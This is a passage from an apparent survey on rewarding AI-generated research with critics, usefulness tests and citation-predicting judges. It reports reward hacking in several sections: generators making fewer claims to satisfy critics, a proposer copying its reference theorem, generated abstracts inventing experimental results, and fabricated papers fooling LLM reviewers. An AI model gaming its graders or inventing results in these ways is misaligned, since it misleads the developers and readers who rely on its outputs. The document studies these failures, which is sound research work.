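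| How the fabricated paper tried to convince | Accepted | At least one reviewer questioned its integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Chose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| Used all of these together | 52.0% | 51.7% |

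With a slightly lower passing score, acceptance reached 82.0% for papers that claimed very large improvements. Even at the higher passing score, the panel accepted fabricated papers at least as often as real submissions. Filtering with such a panel can reduce the share of genuine papers. If 20% of papers were genuine and passed 32% of the time, and the rest were fabrications that passed 52% of the time, only 13% of the accepted papers would be genuine.

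The reviewers sometimes flagged a fabricated paper and accepted it anyway. o3 gave a passing score to 26% to 52% of the fabricated papers it had flagged, depending on the method of deception. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly asked the reviewers to check for fabrication in a set of 50 fabricated papers and 50 real submissions. The share of papers that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional papers accepted may have been real.

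Warnings from one reviewer, o3, were more useful than the scores. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. If the developer rejected everything o3 flagged, $\phi/\psi$ would be about 3, enough to raise precision from 0.20 to 0.43. The other two models flagged none of the fabrications. All three models are now old, and they could not run code or inspect data. But GPT-5 had no feedback from the panel, whereas a writer trained on reviewers' scores, as in *CycleResearcher*, would have many chances to learn what they overlook.

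### When criticism rewards saying less

Critics that are too hard to satisfy can also do harm. Suppose that each claim in a paper independently has a 90% chance of surviving criticism, and that one successful objection is enough to reject the paper. A paper with one claim survives 90% of the time, while a paper with ten survives only 35%. Training on the survivors would teach the generator to make fewer claims, even if all of its claims were equally well supported.

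This happened to some extent in *RLAC* when the critic was kept fixed instead of being trained alongside the generator. The table gives the average number of facts per biography for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| With a fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| With a critic that kept learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

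With the fixed critic, the generator had the highest share of correct facts, partly because it stated fewer facts. A developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen the less informative model.

The safest version of the paper on garbled text would claim only that one small model needed fewer steps in five particular runs. That claim would be hard to criticize but would teach few readers anything. A more ambitious paper invites more objections because it contradicts more of what critics believe. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers with expected results and 40% of sound papers with surprising ones. If a paper had to pass three independent critics, 73% of the sound papers with expected results would survive, but only 22% of those with surprising results. If the generator started with equal numbers of both and imitated the surviving papers each round, after three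 rounds it would write about 38 sound papers with expected results for every sound paper with a surprising one.

A developer can limit this by penalizing the critic for false objections. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* withholds reward for reported flaws that do not exist. Elasky and colleagues left their critics free to agree with a solution, and in their study debate led to fewer wrong solutions being accepted without many more correct ones being rejected. Asking a critic to be fair is probably not enough, since the critic that Google DeepMind trained ignored that instruction once winning earned more reward. The developer can also compare papers that answer the same question and count the claims that hold up, so that a paper with ten supported claims and one mistake does not automatically lose to a paper that makes almost no claims.

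## Can later usefulness stand in for correctness?

Critics look for faults in a paper, but a developer can instead test whether it is useful. Usefulness, which is not the same as correctness, can mean that a model improves after training on the paper or that later research succeeds by building on it. The first is easier to measure, because a developer can train a small model in an afternoon, whereas later research takes months.

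### Training a copy to see what it learns

The most direct method puts one training loop inside another. The generator writes some training text, a copy of a model trains on that text, and a test measures the change. The improvement then serves as the reward for the text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a loop of this kind, called SEAL, to teach a model facts from short passages:

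1. A model with seven billion parameters reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains on the passage and the list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and a grader compares its answers with reference answers.
4. The developer keeps the list whose copy scored best and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

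The last step uses the keep-the-best method from ReST-EM, which the researchers chose because GRPO was unstable here. After two rounds on 50 passages each, they tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the copy trained on | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
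| Passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's list | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the trained model's list | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The loop clearly taught the model to write better lists, although its 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column could easily be chance. But Zweiger and colleagues got the same benefit much more easily by asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, which brought accuracy to 49.4%. Training with the loop then raised it to 55.6%. In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model learned to choose its own training settings, and the share of choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of this size could solve them.

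One round required 750 training runs because the researchers ran each of the 250 lists with three random seeds. The runs took six hours on two H100 processors. Chaudhry's small GRPO experiment scored 19,200 outputs. At the same rate, one training run per output would take more than six days.

The reward also depends on what the model already knows. A list that teaches one model a new fact is no use to a model that already knows it, so the researchers had to measure every reward on the current version of the model. The model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it trained on new ones, and the reward did not account for that loss.

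### Estimating the effect without a training run

A developer can estimate how much a document would help by using gradients. The gradient of a model's loss shows how a small change in each weight would affect its errors, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces them. Let $g$ be the gradient on a document and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a reference set that represents what the model should learn. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the document lowers the reference loss by approximately

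$$\eta\,\langle g,\; g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where the brackets stand for the inner product. In a model with two weights and $g_{\text{ref}} = (3, 4)$, a document with gradient $(4, 3)$ has an inner product of 24 and helps. A document with gradient $(4, -3)$ has an inner product of zero and makes no difference.

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a document's value as training data from its text. They trained eight language models alongside it. At each step, they calculated how changing the network's ratings would have altered those models' loss on held-out text, and adjusted the network to lower that loss. They then discarded the lowest-rated documents before training new models. Discarding 75% of documents worked best for the Pile, which is loosely filtered, and 10% for C4, which is carefully cleaned.

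At best, a model with a billion parameters matched the unfiltered result with 46.6% less computation. Training the rater took 58.4% of the computation for one such model, so even at the best rate, the savings would exceed that amount only with the second model. The ratings also improved models of other sizes in 73 of 84 comparisons. The rater gave low scores to wrongly encoded text, scanning errors and long runs of blank space. It would probably detect the garbled documents in the running example, but it might miss a false paper about them, because such a paper can be fluent. Calian and colleagues did not test the method on model-written text, although they suggest it as a promising use.

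In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), gradients provide the reward for training a generator. With the direct loop, the developer gets one score for a whole dataset, and the researchers estimate that this could cost thousands of times more than ordinary reinforcement learning. They instead gave example $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the copy's training and calculated

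$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the target measurement after training. The reward $r_i$ is the amount by which a little more weight on that example would have raised the target, so a single training run can score every example.

This gave the researchers control precise enough to put a readable QR code in the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases would produce the code. The QR code had nothing to do with the content of the articles, so a reward based on usefulness can shape a model through properties of the text that are unrelated to its truth.

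### Rewarding the writer of useful exercises

*CompassPlay* applies the gradient method to self-play, in which a proposer writes problems and a solver learns from them. Proposers commonly earn more for problems that the solver rarely gets right, but two equally hard problems can differ in how much they teach. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer according to

$$\cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g,\; g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

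Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from getting a higher reward simply by writing problems with large gradients. In the main experiment, the solver trained only on programming problems, while the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

| | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
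| Reward for gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

With three runs per method, the programming gain of 1.5 points is well outside the variation between runs. The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

SOAR, which trains copies of the solver, illustrates how much compute the direct loop can take. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, whereas 200 steps with gradients took 95. Each SOAR step involved 16 training runs but produced only two to four distinct rewards for 256 problems, so the proposer could learn little about which problems had helped. The comparison rests on a single run of SOAR, whose code had not been released.

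It is unclear how far developers can trust such simple gradient comparisons. Thrush and colleagues' generator failed with a similar approximation and succeeded only when the calculation accounted for how a modern optimiser adapts its step sizes. But writing a pattern into a model's weights probably requires more precision than ranking programming problems.

A developer can also measure a student's progress without training it. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) described an early reward for "learning progress". In *WST* (2025), a teacher model writes instructions for a question, and its reward depends on whether a student model answers better with them than its average over ten attempts without them. *Sherpa* (2026) extends this to a conversation and also tests what the student can do without the conversation. These tests take much less computing than a training run, but a teacher could raise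 the score by giving away the answer unless the developer prevents it.

### Agents that build the data and run the training

A developer can give an agent a model to improve and judge the agent by the result, instead of rewarding a generator for each piece of text. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this with PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, one H20 processor and ten hours. The agent must find or write training data, run the training and submit an improved model. The test covers four base models and seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and health questions.

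The researchers gave the agent standard procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. The average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 as the agent, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The base models scored 7.5 without further training, and their developers' instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1. The agents were therefore far behind human teams, who had much more than the agents' one processor and ten hours.

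On one base model, removing the data procedures lowered the score from 32.6 to 29.1, while removing the training procedures lowered it to 20.2. Reliable engineering therefore mattered more than help with the data in this test.

Most attempts failed to improve the model. In one set of runs, the agent trained and evaluated 111 versions, of which seven were lasting improvements. The changes most often associated with progress were choosing data that resembled the benchmark and matching its format. In a run on expert science questions, for instance, the early gains came from adding multiple-choice science data and keeping the benchmark's answer format. Such changes raise a model's score on a particular test, but the gain is weak evidence that the training data contained good science.

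### How small a gain can a test detect?

A single research paper would probably change a model's general ability very little, and small changes are hard to measure. If a model answers a share $a$ of $n$ test items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 60% measured on 500 items has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a half-point gain could not be distinguished from noise. For half a point to equal two standard errors, each model would need to answer about 77,000 items. Even then, a test that required a difference of two standard errors would miss a real half-point gain about half the time.

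A paired test is much more efficient. The developer gives both models the same items and looks only at those on which exactly one of them is right. If training corrects a share $b$ of the answers and spoils a share $c$, the gain is $b - c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The next table shows how many items are needed for a gain to equal two standard errors, assuming 60% accuracy in the independent tests and changes to 10% of the answers in the paired tests.

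| Gain in percentage points | Independent tests, items per model | Paired test, items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 770 | 160 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 19,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 77,000 | 16,000 |

Pairing the items does not remove the randomness of training. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, the average programming score under the difficulty reward had a standard deviation of 0.72 points across three seeds. If runs with and without a given paper varied that much, a developer would need about 17 runs of each kind for a half-point difference to reach two standard errors. Fine-tuning on one paper might vary less than a long reinforcement learning run, but the effect of one paper might also be far below half a point.

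Training on papers in batches makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose 100 papers each raise the model's score by 0.05 points and their effects add up. Training on all of them would raise it by five points, which is more than three standard errors in a paired test on 500 items. But the developer would learn only that the batch helped. If 20 of the papers were false, they would get the same credit as the rest.

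The developer could separate the papers' effects by training many models, each on a random half of the batch, and comparing the models trained on a given paper with the rest. This tests every paper at once. If scores had a standard deviation of one point between runs, an effect of half a point would reach two standard errors after 64 runs, but an effect of 0.05 points would require 6,400. A more practical approach would be to compare kinds of papers, such as those with and without a control experiment, and credit each kind rather than each paper.

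SEAL avoided much of this problem because its questions were about the passage the copy had trained on. Each passage had only about five questions, so one answer moved the score by 20 points, but the effect was large enough to show up across many passages. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains programming agents, looks for tasks that a teacher solves more often than a student. This selection is similarly noisy because it relies on four or eight attempts by each, and the paper acknowledges that a single attempt can determine whether a task qualifies. Gradient methods reduce this noise by measuring small changes in loss instead of counting right answers, but they estimate only how a small training step affects loss on the chosen reference set.

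### Reuse in later work

Usefulness in the second sense is closer to what people value in research. A good lemma helps people prove later theorems, and a good method makes later experiments work.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses a small version of this signal to create mathematics training data. A teacher model breaks a hard problem into easier ones and solves them. Students that failed the hard problem then try it again after seeing the easier problems and their solutions. The breakdown counts as effective if at least one student's accuracy rises. Otherwise, the teacher tries a different breakdown.

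A rule like this can reward luck. Suppose a student has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and fails every time in the first test. Over eight new attempts, it has a 34% chance of at least one success even if the worked examples are useless. If the teacher proposes three breakdowns, the chance that at least one appears to help is 71%.

Developers could apply the idea to research by keeping a library of results. CausalSmith, for example, adds proven lemmas to a library that later runs can use. A developer could score a lemma by removing it and checking whether later proofs fail or become much longer. Counting how often a lemma appears would be easier, but it would favour trivial facts that many proofs mention without needing.

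Successful reuse of an experimental result is real but limited evidence that the result is correct. Suppose 20% of the papers in a library are sound, and a later project succeeds 40% of the time if it builds on a sound paper and 20% of the time if it builds on an unsound one. One success doubles the odds that the paper is sound, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. Successes in three independent projects raise it to 67%.

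The developer also has to find out whether the paper contributed to those successes. Suppose that 30% of projects succeed without access to the garbled-text paper and 33% succeed with it. The developer would need about 1,900 projects in each group for that difference to reach two standard errors. That could be feasible if each project is an automatic proof attempt, but not if each takes an agent six days.

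Successful reuse, like a good benchmark result, can also reward a method whose explanation is false. Later projects would expose a false explanation of the 15% saving only if they relied on it, for example by cleaning the data and expecting the saving to disappear. Meanwhile, the generator may have changed a great deal before the credit arrives. (Reuse by human scientists leaves a record in citations, which the next section discusses.)

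Judging a paper by its later usefulness also requires deciding whether the later work succeeded. If a model grader makes that decision, a false paper can earn credit by supporting another false paper that the grader rates highly. A generator that wrote both could produce a whole literature of false papers that earn credit by supporting one another.

### Useful but false, true but useless

A false document can improve a model's score by teaching it something other than the false content, such as how to format its answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50% of a set of multiple-choice questions but writes only 60% of its answers in a form that the marking program can read. It scores 30%. The developer then trains it on 1,000 questions with invented answers, all in the right format. The model now formats 95% of its answers correctly, but the false information has reduced the share of questions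 it can answer to 45%. Its score rises to about 43%, although it knows less than before.

One way to detect this is to train a second copy of the model on the same document with its conclusions reversed. If both copies improve equally, the improvement is not evidence for the conclusions. Even random rewards can produce a gain, as discussed in the section on how to tell whether a filter has worked.

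Some methods combine the usefulness score with a separate check. *Optimsyn* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that guide how question-answer pairs are generated for training. It multiplies each pair's estimated effect on the target model by a validity check, but the check covers only formatting, triviality and safety, so a well-formatted false answer could still pass. Pedagogical RL, a method described in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), scores a solution by how easily a student can learn it and multiplies that score by whether the solution is correct, so a wrong solution scores zero. This works in mathematics because the answers are known.

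The opposite error is to discard true work that brings no measurable benefit. The student may already have learned the result, or the test may not cover it. A finding about very large models may not improve the small copy that a developer can afford to train. DataRater also gave low ratings to tables of numbers and non-English text, both of which can be accurate. Its goal was to help models predict more text from the same collection, and accurate tables may not help much with that.

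The same goal could penalise a discovery. If 50 held-out documents attribute slow training to garbled text and one attributes it to something else, a paper that correctly refutes the common view would make those 50 documents harder to predict. A rater trained on that collection might therefore value the paper less than one that repeats the mistake.

The test can also leak into the training data. After each evaluation, the agents in *AutoTrainess* receive 15 randomly chosen test examples with the correct answers, to help them diagnose errors. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so three evaluations would reveal about 88% of them on average. The agent is instructed to remove leaked data before training, but this safeguard depends on the same agent whose work is being evaluated.

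A proposer can learn to copy a reference it is shown if copying raises its reward. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* showed the proposer a theorem and rewarded new theorems whose proofs had similar gradients. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the original, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of difference from the original suppressed the copying. A research generator that could see its reference papers might likewise learn to paraphrase them in ways that a simple comparison of words would miss.

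### Where the answer key went

Most of these methods still use an answer key. SEAL needs questions and answers for every passage. *CompassPlay* checks programming solutions by running them and uses known solutions as a reference. *MagicBeanStalk* starts from problems with verified answers. DataRater needs only held-out text, but it measures whether a document helps predict that text, even if that text is false.

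Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in front of it. This would work for passages the developer already trusts. With a new paper, the answers would come from the paper itself, so the test would reward a false paper as long as it was easy to learn. For example, a copy trained on the garbled-text paper would earn full marks for answering that garbled text explains the saving, even if that explanation is wrong.

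However, the answer key does not have to cover the paper being judged. The programming problems in *CompassPlay* earned credit for their effect on a few mathematics problems. A developer could similarly test whether a paper helps a model predict the results of other experiments. If the explanation in the garbled-text paper is right, a model that has learned it should be better at predicting what happens when somebody cleans the data or adds more garbled text. The developer would need experiments whose results are known but do not appear in any training text.

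Running such experiments for one paper would make little sense, because they could test its claim directly. But if the developer kept the results secret, the 60 training runs needed to check the garbled-text paper's causal claim could also provide test questions for hundreds of papers about training data. With so few results, the developer could identify a kind of paper that consistently improves predictions, but could rarely show that a single paper was correct.

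## Can citations teach a model which work matters?

Scientists usually cite the papers they build on, so citations are a public record of reuse. They also offer some evidence of a paper's importance, which no experiment can settle. But a new output has no citations. It can get them only after somebody publishes it and scientists read it, use it and publish work of their own, which takes years. If a developer published every draft and waited two years for citations before each training step, the 300 steps of Chaudhry's small experiment would take 600 years.

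A developer can avoid waiting for citations by training a grader on those that older papers have already received. The grader then reads a new output and predicts how well cited it would be. This takes seconds, but the grader can mispredict citations, which adds to the error from using citations to measure a paper's value.

### A judge trained on past citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their version of this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. By taste they mean the ability to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact. They define the impact of a paper $p$ as all the citations it can expect to receive:

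$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. In practice they had to use the citations counted so far.

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. They drew the papers from 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024, and kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

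The judge, a language model, read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasoned in writing and chose one. It received a reward of 1 if the chosen paper had more citations and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each pair. The judge's answers in this stage of training could be checked, but only for whether they identified the paper with more citations.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that a judge with 30 billion parameters got right.

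| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it was right both times. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. Some smaller models started near zero, so part of their large gains came from learning to answer consistently. On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training, and the trained judge's 1.1-point lead over it could easily be chance.

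Other results also suggest that the judge learned something general. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from the last four months of 2025. These papers appeared after the original model was released, so it can't have memorised the answers. A judge trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics.

Tong and colleagues then controlled for authors and topics. In one set of 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another set of 245 pairs, the two papers were on closely similar topics. Training still improved the 30-billion-parameter judge and a smaller one by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judges had therefore learned more than which authors are famous and which topics are popular.

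### Using the judge to train a generator

Tong and colleagues then trained models to propose ideas. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It did this eight times, and the judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas. As in Motwani and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the reward was the win rate, so an idea that beat five of the other seven received a reward of 0.71. If the judge's choices form a consistent ranking of all eight, the best idea gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst gets −1.53.

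The judge in this stage had only four billion parameters and had scored 77.3% on the first citation test, against the larger judge's 82.7%. After training on 4,000 papers, the generators wrote ideas for 200 new ones. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared these ideas with those of the untrained generators and chose the winners by majority vote. The table shows how often the trained 30-billion-parameter generator won.

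| Judge that supplied the reward | Papers from the training months | Papers from later months |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that had not improved would win about 50% of the time, so an untrained judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement in the first column. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5 points there and 12.5 points in the second column, gains of about two and three standard errors. The citation data probably helped, but most of the measured improvement came from optimizing for the judgments of a model that had never trained on citations.

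### Easy pairs and invented results

The judge was tested on pairs of papers that differed widely in citations or review scores. In the first citation test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. For the test on review scores, Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

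Eight follow-ups to the same paper by the same generator are presumably much closer in quality. If a judge's errors are normally distributed and it is right 80% of the time at a given quality gap, it would be right only 58% of the time at a quarter of that gap. Averaging over the 28 pairwise comparisons removes some of this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that favours the same ideas in every comparison.

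Biology was harder, even though the gaps there were wide. The four-billion-parameter judge, which trained the generators, reached only 56.3%, a gain of five pairs out of 160. A developer should therefore test such a judge in the field where it will be used.

A more serious problem is that the judge reads only titles and abstracts. The generator had to write its idea as an ordinary abstract, so it reported results of experiments that nobody had run. One trained generator's abstract stated that MarketFlow, its proposed system for financial reasoning, made fewer errors than existing models. The untrained generator invented results too, so the training may not have caused this. But neither the judge nor the three evaluating models had any way to penalise invented results. Reviewers in *BadScientist* were most easily fooled by invented claims of large improvements, and a generator trained on win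 rates could learn to make such claims.

The evaluation also used the same question as the training, which was which of two papers would receive more citations. Tong and colleagues point out that the three evaluating models together answered this correctly for 84.4% of real pairs. That is good evidence that the models can predict the citations of finished human papers, but not that they can assess untested ideas. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded", and better branding may well attract citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. When people have carried out other model-written ideas, those ideas have lost their apparent advantage (see the section on running code and formal proof).

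### Do experts rate highly cited papers more highly?

Predicting citations, even perfectly, is useful only if citations reflect the quality of research. The best evidence comes from Britain's Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which at least two experts score each piece of work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues had temporary access to these scores and compared them with citations for 87,739 articles (*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, 2022).

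They first adjusted the citation count $c_k$ of each article for its field and year:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\ln(1+c_k)}{\text{average of }\ln(1+c)\text{ in that field and year}}$$

The logarithm stops a few very highly cited articles from dominating the average. If the field's average is 2.0, an article with 19 citations scores 1.5.

The correlation between this score and the experts' ratings was positive in all 34 subject areas, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was 0.57 in chemistry and 0.35 in mathematics, and the weakest correlations were in the arts and humanities. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of $r$ means that the more cited of two random articles is also the better one, according to the experts, with probability

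$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 69% in chemistry and 61% in mathematics. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would do no better than these rates on random pairs, unless it also detected qualities that citations don't reflect. Most of Tong and colleagues' training pairs come from physics, one of the fields where citations track expert ratings best.

Very high citation counts did not guarantee quality either. In every subject area, at least one of the 25 most cited articles received less than the top rating of four stars. In most areas, the 25 articles averaged below 3.5, so any one of them was more likely than not to receive less than four stars.

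The experts' scores are imperfect too. Each assessor had about 370 pieces of work to score in a year, often outside their own speciality. In 11 of the 34 areas, assessors could consult citation data when they disagreed, which may have raised the correlation slightly. Universities submitted what they considered their best work, which tends to weaken correlations. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether citations can separate sound papers from the mostly flawed ones that a generator might write.

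Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides quality. Thelwall and colleagues mention giving background, refuting earlier work, and a tendency to cite friends, editors and well-known scholars. A paper can also be valuable without attracting citations. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) gives the example of work that disproves earlier studies and so ends a line of research. If somebody showed that smaller steps alone explain the 15% saving in the garbled-text paper, researchers might drop the subject. The refutation would then have few citations, while the original paper would keep the ones it already had.

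### Papers that fail to replicate

A study replicates if repeating it finds the same effect. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three projects that had repeated 80 published studies, mostly in psychology and economics. In the psychology project, 39% of the studies replicated, compared with 61% in the economics project and 62% of the studies from the journals *Nature* and *Science*.

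By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That is a large gap for psychology, where a typical paper in the journals concerned received three to six a year. The gap was widest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, but it did not differ significantly between the three replication projects.

The gap persisted after the failed replications appeared, and later corrections do not explain it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read about 2,000 later citations of the failed papers and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure.

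Serra-Garcia and Gneezy mention an earlier analysis that found a slight tendency for papers that replicate to be cited more, not less. It pooled all the replication projects without adjusting for other differences. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left out some of those projects because the researchers had chosen which studies to repeat. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis that found failed papers circulate "as quickly as replicating papers". The size and even the direction of the gap are therefore uncertain, and 80 papers from a few journals are a small sample. But none of these results suggests that citations are much use for finding the papers that replicate.

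This is compatible with the positive correlations with expert ratings, because the experts rated originality and significance as well as rigour, and a paper can be original, widely discussed and wrong. The way journals select papers could also produce the pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they could not test this.

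Suppose a journal receives 400 submissions: 100 interesting and sound, 100 interesting and unsound, 100 dull and sound, and 100 dull and unsound. It rejects only the dull, unsound ones. All the dull papers it publishes are therefore sound, but only half of the interesting ones are. If the interesting papers get more citations, the more cited papers in that journal will be less likely to be sound, even though interest and soundness were unrelated among the submissions.

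A filter based on predicted citations could then make the training set worse by accepting unsound papers more often than sound ones. A developer could more safely use predicted citations to choose among results that have passed other tests or to decide which ideas to test first.

### Late recognition, fame and fashion

Some papers attract little notice for years and then become influential. Suppose one paper receives 40 citations in its first year and the number halves each year after that, while another starts with four and the number doubles each year.

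| Total citations after | Early success | Late success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 4 |
| 2 years | 60 | 12 |
| 4 years | 75 | 60 |
| 5 years | 78 | 124 |

After one year the difference is 36 citations, or 90% of the higher count, so the pair would qualify even for Tong and colleagues' stricter test set. The answer key would then be wrong by their own definition of impact. The 2025 papers in their data had between 7 and 19 months to collect citations. Many of the training papers were older, which reduces the problem in training. They also suggest modelling how citations change over time.

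It is hard to tell how often this matters. When Thelwall and colleagues analysed only older articles, with at least five years of citations instead of two, the correlations with expert ratings barely changed. Late recognition may therefore be rare. But the experts also judged the articles within a few years of publication, and could have overlooked the same ones.

Fame affects citations. Thelwall and colleagues describe a rich-get-richer effect, in which papers attract new citations partly because they already have many. Tong and colleagues' judge learned to use fame where it could. When it compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting information from text, it correctly chose Google's report and listed "Institutional and Brand Influence" among its reasons. The test with matched authors shows that the judge had learned something besides fame, but it doesn't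 show that the judge ignores fame when an abstract reveals it.

Following fashion is the closest a generator can come to benefiting from fame. The evaluating models' judgments often favored ideas that fitted current trends or that many people could easily adopt. These qualities predict citations, but a generator trained on them would probably produce too little work on unfashionable questions. It might also produce too little work that is hard to build on, such as careful negative results.

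### Scoring quality directly

A developer could ask a model how good a paper is instead of using citations. In most fields, ChatGPT's scores agreed with expert judgements better than citation rates did, according to studies that Thelwall and Yang review. A model can also score a paper as soon as it is written, before anyone has cited it.

The scores improve when the developer averages many attempts. Thelwall and Yang found a less expensive way to do this for 96,800 articles, using the probability that the model assigned to each possible score:

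$$\text{average score} = \sum_{s=1}^{4} s\cdot P(s)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to three stars and 0.4 to four, the average is 3.4. Averages like this agreed slightly better with the experts than ordinary scores did. Asking the model to state the percentages gave much worse results.

One weakness of these comparisons is that they are indirect. The organisers destroyed the experts' scores for individual articles and published only totals for each university department, so Thelwall and Yang had to compare each article's score with the average for its department. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) points out that earlier tests on published articles all relied on such indirect measures or on the research team's own ratings.

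Whether ChatGPT seems to score research well can depend on the standard its scores are compared with. According to *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024), its scores correlated positively with citations in every field, including medicine. In an earlier study, however, its scores correlated negatively with departmental ratings in clinical medicine.

Models also seem to do worse on ideas than on published articles. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared several models' scores for research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. No model's scores correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any quality, and by the formula above, a correlation of 0.35 means agreement on about 61% of pairs. The models gave nearly every idea a middling score. Newer models may do better, and making them choose between two ideas at least prevents them from rating everything as average.

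### When authors write for the predictor

A grader can learn from human papers which kinds of writing go with good research without learning what makes research good. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) looked for this problem in 99,277 articles. It compared how hard each abstract was to read, based on word and sentence length, with ChatGPT's scores and experts' ratings.

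ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read in 23 of 34 subject areas, but the experts did so in only nine. In engineering, for example, the correlation between reading difficulty and score was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts. Citation counts did not follow the same pattern, and in several medical and scientific fields, harder abstracts tended to have slightly fewer citations.

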